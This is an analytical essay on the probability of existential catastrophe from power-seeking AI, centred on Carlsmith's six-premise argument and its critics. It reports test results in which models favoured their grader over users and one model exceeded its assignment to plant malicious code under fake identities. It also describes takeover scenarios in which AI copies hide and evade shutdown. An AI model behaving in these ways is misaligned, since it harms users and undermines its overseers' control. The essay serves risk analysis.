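Suppose an argument has six premises, each with a probability of 90%. Each has a 10% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 60%, and the conclusion's probability is at least 40%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 53%, but that is the probability that all six hold only if the premises are independent or each figure is conditional on the earlier premises. Premises may look independent when they aren't. The probability that all six hold can range from 40%, if each fails in a different tenth of the possible futures, to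 90%, if they all fail in the same tenth. The conclusion could be more probable still if it can come true in ways the argument leaves out.

The minimum probability guaranteed for the conclusion falls as uncertain premises are added. With ten premises at 90% each, it is zero. If a term changes meaning within the argument, the theorem does not apply, so even certainty about every premise guarantees nothing about the conclusion.

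Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can give the wrong answer when one of them has the form "if A then B". In elementary logic, such a premise is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose A has a probability of 0.8, and B has a probability of 0.5 given A. Then "if A then B" is false with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it is true with probability 0.6, not 0.5. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.6 gives 0.48, but the probability that A and B are both true is only 0.4. Adams's theorem gives the correct figure, because the premises' improbabilities, 0.2 and 0.4, add up to 0.6, and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

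Suppose someone gives 90% to each of the first four premises of Dung's argument (the fifth is true by definition). If the figures for the "if" premises are conditional probabilities, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If they are probabilities of the elementary-logic conditionals, it is at least 60%. A sceptic can coherently give all four premises 60% if the "if" figures are conditional probabilities, which makes the lower bound about 13%. With elementary-logic conditionals, the same four figures are impossible. No two of the premises can be false together, because each "if" premise is false only when the steps before it have come true, so the probability that one of the four is false would be the sum of four 40% chances, or 160%.

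People who consider a premise like "if someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned" usually imagine that someone has built it and then ask how likely misalignment would be. Their answers are conditional probabilities, so the chain rule is the right way to combine them.

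## How does the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI work?

In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step of the argument and multiplied them, which Bostrom had not done. He estimated a chance of about 5% that misaligned power-seeking causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date because many of his readers can expect to live that long.

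The argument has six premises, and each probability is conditional on the premises before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (65%).
2. Given 1, there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Given 1 and 2, it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
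4. Given 1 to 3, some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Given 1 to 4, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40%).
6. Given 1 to 5, the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

### What counts as an APS system

An APS system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
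- **Agentic planning.** It uses a model of the world to make plans, and carries them out in pursuit of objectives. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that merely writes out a business plan on request.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could work out what would happen if it resisted shutdown about as well as a person could, and use the answer in its plans. AlphaGo fails this test because its model covers only the Go board.

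A system can have all three without being good at everything. One that excelled only at hacking would qualify. So would a group of simpler programs, if one proposed business plans, another predicted their profits, a third checked whether the plans were legal, and a fourth assigned the tasks.

Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for what counts as an APS system, and he admits that some APS systems might not threaten anyone. A reader who replaces "APS system" with "superintelligence" should lower the probability of premise 1 but probably raise the probability of premise 5, because a superintelligence that sought power would be harder to stop.

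### Can developers build these systems, and will they want to?

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 drew on other people's forecasts. The probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was above 65% in a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the median date for the first artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2038. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave inconsistent answers. Depending on how the question was put, their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, but their median for the full automation of labour by the same year was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith thought that a probability below 10% for premise 1 would be oddly confident.

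Progress since then makes 65% look low. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes in about half of attempts. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model was already at about 12 hours, although the uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

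METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI developer Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Tom Davidson, whose forecasting work Carlsmith had also cited, responded in *Updates from METR report* (2026) by shifting his forecast for AI that fully automates AI research strongly towards earlier dates. But outsiders can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which discloses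 the redactions.

There are good reasons not to read a 27-hour time horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job:

- METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, not one that takes an experienced employee two hours and relies on years of background knowledge.
- Models do worse where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful.
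- Companies' own records show shorter tasks. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times the task length in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length in Google's, at an 80% success rate.

These points matter a lot for whether AI will replace researchers in 2027, but much less for premise 1, which allows until 2070. A 40-fold gap is a little over five doublings, so real work would lag the tests by about 19 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, or by a little over five years at one doubling a year. Naam argues that the gap is widening, so the lag could be longer, but it would have to last for decades to make premise 1 false.

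Premise 1 also requires superhuman performance at only *some* set of tasks that bring power. Hacking is a candidate because a model in training gets a clear signal when a break-in succeeds. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, using routes the testers had not planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

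This doesn't show that the models outperform the best human hackers. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its "Elite" ones. The testers also told the models to attack, so the result is evidence of the models' ability, not of what they would do without that instruction.

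Premise 2 focuses on agentic planning and strategic awareness because Carlsmith takes it for granted that people will want advanced capabilities. He gives three reasons to expect systems with both properties. First, these properties are useful for tasks such as running a company or a research project. Second, cheap training methods may produce them even when developers aren't seeking them, since a model that learns from the internet's text also learns how the world works. Third, they may emerge as by-products of training a system intensively for something else. He counts all three as incentives. If customers want tables and flammable wood is the only affordable material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if everyone would prefer fireproof ones.

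Carlsmith gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because narrow tools might do most of the work. He noted that people have a poor record of predicting which tasks require a particular human ability. Before 2021, for example, one might have expected complex coding to require high-level planning, but it wasn't clear that the models then writing code did any. This doubt has weakened now that companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It remains because an agent that can plan a day of programming might still not take its own power into account when it plans.

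### What premise 3 compares

Premise 3 concerns what Carlsmith calls *practical* PS-alignment, where "PS" stands for power-seeking. A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking in the situations it will actually meet, whereas *full* PS-alignment would require this in every physically possible situation. Carlsmith compares practical PS-alignment to hiring a contractor who cares only about money, which works if the client pays for the job, keeps the bank details private and can call the police.

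Developers can therefore succeed either by giving a system objectives that are safe in more situations or by keeping it out of situations where its objectives are dangerous. The second approach gets harder as the system's abilities grow, just as it is harder to keep the bank details from a contractor who is a brilliant hacker.

Misaligned behaviour that involves no power-seeking is irrelevant to the premise, even if it does serious harm. Carlsmith's example is an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during storms.

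Premise 3 is also a comparison, so it can be false even if alignment is extremely difficult, provided that misaligned systems look bad enough that nobody wants them. Carlsmith expects that if developers can't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, they will struggle to sell the robots, which therefore won't become widespread. The dangerous systems are the ones that do valuable work and pass their tests, but would seek power in some situation they later encounter.

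Carlsmith gives several reasons why such systems might be much easier to build than safe ones. Developers have to reward something they can measure, and a system may find ways to score well that they did not want. One AI was supposed to finish a boat race and was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the way, but it drove in circles hitting the same blocks. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith gave the extreme case of a system that is trained on human ratings and seizes the rater's arm to press the button for ten out of ten.

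Training a system on a perfect measure of success may still give it the wrong objective. Suppose developers train a system to escape from mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit, and nobody would notice until it was put in a maze where the arrow was somewhere else.

Testing can also teach a system to pass tests. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to reproduce quickly only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

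Carlsmith nevertheless thought premise 3 more likely false than true. Training that penalises any visible power-seeking might remove most of the tendency, and limits on a system's abilities, time horizon and surroundings could prevent much of the rest. Deliberate deception requires a system that cares about the future, expects to gain from deployment and escapes detection by people looking for this behaviour. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and he expected lawsuits, regulation and fear for their own safety to make developers cautious.

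### What current models show about premise 3

Rose Hadshar's 2023 paper *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* found many examples of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals, but no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Researchers have since run experiments that bear more directly on the premise.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues tested whether training makes a model pursue a higher score. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training, taught each one that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another, and observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader wanted. This fits Carlsmith's worry that training can teach a model to pursue a measure of the intended goal instead of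 the goal itself. It doesn't show that such a model would seize power to raise its score, or that the tendency would survive safety training.

The security company Socket describes another set of tests in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects outside its assignment. It wrote malicious code, invented fake identities, and made honest contributions to win developers' trust before trying to add the malicious code. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they explicitly prohibited it.

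One clear instruction cut the behaviour about thirtyfold, which suggests that some misbehaviour is easy to prevent and counts against premise 3. But practical alignment depends on how a system behaves in every situation it will actually meet. If each run independently carried a 0.4% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack in a thousand runs would be 98%. A failure that is rare in laboratory tests could therefore be nearly certain to occur in a product with millions of users.

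The tests don't show how a system with a different task would behave. The model's attacks may have been an overzealous attempt to complete the assignment the testers gave it. They would still count as misaligned on Carlsmith's definition if they came from a problem with what the model was trying to achieve, and not from a misunderstanding of its instructions. In a subset of runs picked as likely to produce violations, the model discussed the limits of its assignment in its written reasoning every time, so it had at least not overlooked them. Taking over a simulated software project also falls far short of gaining lasting power over people.

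Premise 3 concerns how much harder it is to build the safe system than the dangerous but attractive one, and neither experiment measures this. To measure it, researchers would need to know how much extra work it takes to remove the behaviour entirely and how to tell whether they had succeeded.

### From misaligned systems to catastrophe

Premise 4 sets the threshold for serious failure at $1 trillion in damage, in 2021 dollars, summed over all the systems involved. Carlsmith cites estimates of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. If premise 3 is true, developers can easily build systems that look useful but would seek power once deployed, so premise 4 depends largely on whether people use them.

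Carlsmith answers with an analogy in which scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. When a pandemic begins, the chimpanzees can design a vaccine. Other chimpanzees could win an election for a candidate or make a company a billion dollars. Each use gives the chimpanzees a little more influence, and people who refuse to use them fall behind those who do.

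A disastrous failure can become likely even if no single decision is reckless. Hypothetically, if 50 developers each accept an independent 2% chance of a disastrous failure, the chance of at least one such failure is about 64%.

The remaining 35% comes partly from warning shots, smaller failures that Carlsmith expects to happen first and that might prompt people to act. The systems might also have limited abilities or short-term goals, which would cap the damage. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

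Carlsmith put only 40% on premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage is far short of the end of human control. An AI that wanted more power would need computing hardware, money, and machines or people to act for it. Some of these are hard to get secretly, since a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. People would also fight back, perhaps with help from other AI systems. But he thought that a world that had already failed to prevent the earlier steps would be in a dire position to stop this one.

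Carlsmith assigns premise 6 a probability of 95%. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that AI systems would create a good future after taking over, for example because all sufficiently intelligent minds come to value the same things. He is sceptical of that. He accepts that humanity might one day be right to share power with AI, but he wants people to choose this knowingly rather than have systems they no longer control force it on them.

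### How the numbers multiply

The last column of this table gives the probability that each premise is the first to fail.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | All premises so far are true | This premise is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
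| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith's estimates imply about a two-thirds chance that the argument fails at premise 1 or premise 3. Premise 5 has the same 40% probability as premise 3, but the argument is much less likely to fail there because premise 5 comes into play only in the 13.5% of cases where the first four premises hold. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 80% would still double the final probability.

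Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that escapes from a laboratory before anyone chooses to deploy it. Even with that addition, his estimate leaves out the risk of people using obedient AI to seize power and of misaligned AI doing harm without seeking power. A three-premise version of the argument in his appendix also comes to about 5%.

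The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Moderate differences of opinion on each premise are enough to produce this range, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1% and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

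He also had two doubts about the argument as a whole. The story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He had also discussed the subject mainly with friends and colleagues, most of whom were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his estimates, but only roughly.

In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't specify which premises had changed, but earlier dates for APS systems can't explain the rise on their own if the other numbers stay fixed, because certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%, or just under 10% with two points added for omitted routes. Certainty about premises 1 and 2 would raise it to 9.9% before any addition.

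The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for the first two premises. Raising each of them to 95% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall probability of 8.9%. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 60% as well gives 13.4%.

Keeping the other figures fixed may be a mistake, though, because they depend on when premise 1 comes true. Carlsmith doubted premise 3 partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive around 2030, researchers will have had less than a decade since he wrote, and premises 4 and 5 will have 40 years to come true before the deadline. On the other hand, researchers who work with systems much like the dangerous ones can learn more from their tests than anyone could in 2021.

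## Does the argument still work without a fast takeoff or superintelligence?

Bostrom's argument relied mainly on a rapid takeoff, after which a single superintelligence dominated everyone else. Carlsmith reaches much the same conclusion from premises that require neither the rapid takeoff nor the single dominant system. We can test whether the argument needs these two assumptions by removing them one at a time and asking what has to replace them.

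### What the sudden jump was for

In his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that early writing about AI accidents tends to describe one scenario. A single system improves massively in one jump and soon becomes far more capable than any person or other machine. Its makers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues in ways they never intended. In the toy version, a factory owner finds a superintelligent machine on the doorstep and types "maximize paperclip production" into it, and the machine turns the world into paperclips.

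Garfinkel doubted that such jumps were likely and thought the rest of the argument fitted machine learning badly. Systems usually become capable through feedback from their developers, rather than being given a goal once they are already capable. Machine learning also works well for things people can't specify precisely, such as recognising a face, and Garfinkel saw no clear reason why human preferences should be an exception. He said that he was not a technical researcher and that none of these points was decisive.

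The points about goals weaken the paperclip story more than they weaken Carlsmith's version, in which training itself instils the wrong aim. The doubt about jumps could matter more. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, argues that three of Bostrom's claims depend on a discontinuous jump: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. The first claim depends on a jump less than this suggests, since Bostrom gave an example in which a project with a six-month lead wins a year-long takeoff. But the point about trial and error is serious, because if abilities grow gradually, developers should meet weak versions of the problem before they meet one that could kill them.

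In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should notice the danger well before it becomes catastrophic. They presumably won't keep building systems that fail in alarming ways.

### Without a fast takeoff

Carlsmith replies that the basic worry never needed a jump. Advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reasons to disempower people, however long they took to arrive. He separates five ideas that discussions of takeoff often run together:

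- a *fast* takeoff takes little time;
- a *discontinuous* one goes much faster than past trends would have predicted;
- a *concentrated* one leaves one actor or group with far more powerful AI than anyone else;
- in an *intelligence explosion*, AI speeds up AI progress so much that growth becomes explosive;
- in *recursive self-improvement*, a particular system repeatedly improves itself.

A takeoff can be fast without being sudden or confined to one company. For example, METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. That implies a tenfold increase in a year, but the trend could still be smooth and shared by several companies.

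Carlsmith assumes none of the five, but his argument doesn't simply need fewer assumptions than Bostrom's. With a sudden enough jump, nobody has time to react. Without one, the argument needs two further claims: that people keep using dangerous systems after the early failures, and that their attempts to regain control fail.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doubted that there would be a massive jump in AI capabilities, argued that AI could be dangerous without one. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because good work earns it more influence. If developers respond by favouring systems that seem honest, they also reward systems that are good at seeming honest. The trouble may stay small for years. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, for example, and people would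 patch that failure and keep using the technology because replacing it would be expensive. Christiano thinks a fast takeoff would make this worse but writes, "I'm scared even if we have several years."

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the probabilities change.

| | Sudden jump | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this kind of takeoff | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The most capable systems are misaligned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
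| People keep using them despite early failures | 1 (there are none to see) | 0.5 |
| People fail to regain control | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Catastrophe by this route | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Each entry after the first row is conditional on the rows above it. The two columns can't both happen, so we can add their results to get a total of 15%. If we became certain that there will be no jump, the 0.8 would become 1 and the first column would disappear. The argument would still work, but the total would fall to 7.5%. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about whether people will stop in time and whether they can recover if they don't. Changing the last 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the total to 2.5%. Using 0.5 for misalignment in both columns may also be too pessimistic about gradual progress, which gives researchers longer to work on the problem.

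Garfinkel also worries about what he calls justification drift. He suspects motivated reasoning when a community stays equally concerned about AI while its reasons for concern keep changing. Carlsmith agrees that some of the arguments have shifted, but says the central one has stayed fairly constant for him and for others he knows. One way to check for drift is to apply the arithmetic above. A person who gave 15% and then stopped believing in jumps should come down to about 7.5%. If they stay at 15%, they should be able to say which of the other entries went up, and why.

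### Without a single dominant system

Carlsmith argues that AIs could threaten humanity without any single AI taking over the world, since no single human rules the world and chimpanzees are still at our mercy. He thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in misaligned ways and drove most scientific and economic growth. Rivalry among those systems would not necessarily protect humans, just as wars among humans have not put chimpanzees in control.

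The added premise here is that the failures are correlated. If one system is far ahead of the rest, the argument only requires that system to be misaligned. If ten systems are about equally strong, the argument may require most of them to be misaligned, because the well-behaved ones can help people restrain the others. Suppose each of the ten has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misaligned is about 0.1%. If the companies that built them all used the same training method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the probability is 50%. Rival companies tend to use similar methods, but we don't know how similar their failures would be.

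Christiano describes how correlated failures might happen without a conspiracy. During a war or a major cyberattack, a few automated systems fail, which puts other systems in situations unlike anything in their training, and those fail too. Influence-seeking systems behaved well while people could punish them, but now they have no reason to. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out, and the institutions they would use to respond have the same problem.

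What counts as a system also matters. A reviewer of Carlsmith's report, in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, points out that large networks of people and machines do most engineering, and expects automated engineering to be modular too. "An AI that does engineering" may then be thousands of limited programs, and any power-seeking might come from how they interact. The reviewer is more optimistic about this scenario, partly because keeping people at key points in the network looks like a more promising safeguard there. Carlsmith agrees that modularity would be grounds for optimism but doubts that it's safe to assume, because much of the useful thinking would probably still happen inside individual modules.

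### Without superintelligence

Richard Ngo's version of the argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), has no premise about takeoff speed but keeps superhuman intelligence. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want.
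4. The AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Takeoff speed appears only in step 4, as one of several factors that affect whether the AIs succeed, along with how well people understand the systems, how tightly they constrain them and how well governments cooperate. Ngo was most confident in step 1, then 4, then 3, and least confident in 2, each conditional on the steps before it. He worried that his arguments about goals relied too much on what humans are like.

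Ngo had fewer doubts about step 4 than about the steps on goals, whereas Carlsmith gave his premise about permanent disempowerment only 40%. This difference makes sense because Ngo assumes that AIs are much cleverer than people. Carlsmith doesn't assume this, and he notes that beating the best individuals doesn't mean beating the best organisations equipped with the best technology.

Holden Karnofsky argues that humanity could be defeated by AIs no smarter than people. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, assumes AI that is about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using Cotra's estimates, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age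 population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers. He thinks humanity would be in deep trouble if they all turned against it.

Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they could behave well while their numbers grew, recruit human allies to rent property for them, and hide what they were doing on a company's own machines.

The figure of several hundred million copies depends on how much computing power each one needs. If each needed 100 times as much as he assumed, there would be several million, still over ten times the number of people Google or Intel employed. That many might make a company extremely rich, but it's much less obvious that they could defeat everybody else.

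Karnofsky's argument also needs the AIs to coordinate against people, which he openly assumes. He answers the objection that AIs held by many companies and countries would balance one another by saying that this doesn't help if the AIs side together. That's true, but most of the question is whether they would. Coordination is more plausible among copies of one model, which share whatever goals it has, than among rival companies' models. But shared goals don't always give copies a reason to cooperate, and a million copies that each want their own user to succeed have no reason to join forces.

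### Without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also drops the assumption that AIs seek power in a coordinated way. It starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, wages make up around 60% of GDP and consumer spending around 70%, so companies depend on people both to make things and to buy them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content.

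If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these reasons weaken. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to companies that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. People could vote for protection, but the firms that profit from replacing them would have ever more money to influence policy and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer control what happens. In the worse one, they can't compete with AI for land and energy, and some can't afford what they need to survive.

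This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, so making each system do what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent it. The argument instead requires that competition forces the handover almost everywhere, that people can't reverse it, and that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. The last premise is open to doubt, because pensioners and shareholders already live on legally protected income they don't work for. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the states that made those laws depended on human workers and soldiers, and that nobody has seen how a state behaves when it doesn't.

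The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive risks, in which AI causes an abrupt disaster, and accumulative ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes her main example of accumulative risk, a "perfect storm" of manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights. Each harm is survivable, but together they wear society down until it collapses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in a similar way, as smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a critical event, and the economy could be booming throughout.

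Jedlička objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People have organised against technologies they disliked, and their reactions depend as much on what they expect as on what has happened. A rumour of insolvency, for example, can bring down a sound bank. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, but they show only that resistance could fail. Adding resistance to the model doesn't necessarily make the predicted future safer. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

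A gradual loss of influence also might not be an existential catastrophe. The reviewer of Carlsmith's report asked whether "disempowerment" covers a world in which digital minds end up running everything. Carlsmith replied that this would be an edge case for his definition if the digital minds gained control through trades that everyone agreed to, even though most people wouldn't have wanted the result on reflection.

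If a gradual loss of influence counts as a catastrophe, Carlsmith's decomposition omits a route to catastrophe, because his third and fourth premises require AI systems to seek power as a result of faulty objectives. The probability of this route adds to his product, except for cases in which AI systems also seek power in that way, which the product already includes. In 2020, Ngo was inclined to give little credence to arguments of this kind until somebody had explored them much more thoroughly. Kulveit and colleagues have since explored them further and call the risk "substantial", which could mean 2% or 40%.

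## Where does society's ability to respond enter the argument?

If AI improves gradually, people have time to notice its failures and act on them, so a catastrophe also requires that they fail to fix the problem in time. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and stopping it. A laboratory that sees a system try to open a Bitcoin wallet can easily shut it down, but stopping a system is much harder once it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

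Every valid decomposition must contain the premise that correction fails. Without it, all the premises could be true in a future where people stopped the danger. But most authors fold it into other premises:

- Cappelen and colleagues divide it between their two premises. A ban on research would stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, and a successful defence would stop extremely powerful ones from destroying humanity.
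- Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* has four steps: some AI systems become capable enough, some of these are misaligned, some of the misaligned ones seek power, and this leads to a disempowerment that is an existential catastrophe. Society's whole response is inside the last step, along with the separate question of whether disempowerment is a catastrophe.
- Dung's argument has it either in the first premise, about what humanity can build, or in the fifth, about whether the AI succeeds, depending on the meaning of "capable".

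Carlsmith accounts for society's ability to respond mainly in premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 (65%) could be false because people respond to early failures before the damage reaches $1 trillion, and premise 5 (40%) could be false because they recover afterwards. If the first three premises are true, these two give a 26% chance of permanent disempowerment. The other 74% covers both successful correction and the possibility that some systems are too limited to do that much harm, and the two probabilities don't show how much each contributes. Society's ability to respond also affects premise 3, because early failures would give alignment researchers something to study.

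### How correction could work

Weak AI systems are the easiest to correct. They are also the most likely to be caught misbehaving, because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. Carlsmith therefore expects warning shots, including some that researchers provoke deliberately in controlled settings. A serious one could start what he calls a corrective feedback loop, in which companies recall products, governments pass laws and sign agreements, and developers have to build the next system under stricter rules. This could happen several times, with people containing worse and worse failures.

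His historical examples are technologies that people used less than the incentives seemed to favour. Nuclear accidents helped cause a large, perhaps harmful, reduction in nuclear power in countries like the United States. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have expected in 1950. People have also refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

These cases show that societies can hold back, but none is a close match for AI. Nuclear power stations are easy to find, and electricity companies had other fuels. Cloning people was never likely to make anyone much profit. And most countries that had nuclear weapons kept them, which is a bad sign for any plan that requires companies and governments to give up AI they already rely on.

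Carlsmith himself offers climate change as a counterexample. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were forming a consensus by the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He grants that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause.

### How it could fail

A fast takeoff leaves less time to act on warnings, which matters more for responses that take longer. A company can recall a product quickly, but solving a hard research problem may take years. Fast progress also makes a lead of a few months a bigger advantage for whoever is ahead, including a misaligned AI.

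Competition can lead to the use of dangerous AI systems even when people understand the danger. If a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one, cautious developers lose ground to reckless ones, and people who use safe AI to defend themselves against unsafe AI are also at a disadvantage. Carlsmith finds it plausible that nearly all responsible developers will one day know that the best systems would seek power in some realistic situations, and that other people will use those systems anyway.

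Failures can also stay hidden. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so warning shots may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. This may falsely reassure people, as the falling number of accidents does in Bostrom's scenario. Carlsmith adds that the period of clumsy, visible power-seeking could be very short, because a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught.

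### Would people use a warning?

Soares thinks people will get few useful warnings and will waste those they get. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that few AI failures would do a trillion dollars of damage without going on to end humanity, because a small improvement in the quality of thinking can greatly increase what it achieves. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless where a million hours by fourteen-year-olds would not be, and an AI might cross a gap like that in a weekend. In a reply included there, Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect this.

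How much Soares's objection raises the risk depends on what happens instead of the costly but survivable failures. Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's figures imply a 35% chance that damage never reaches a trillion dollars, a 39% chance that it does and people recover, and a 26% chance of permanent disempowerment. If that second outcome almost never happens, its 39 points have to go to the other two. If they all go to disempowerment, the product of the six premises rises from 5.1% to 12.8%. If they all go to futures without a trillion-dollar failure, premise 4 falls to 26%, premise 5 rises to 100%, and the product stays at 5.1%. So Soares also needs the claim that systems would usually go past the survivable range to disempowerment, rather than never reach that range.

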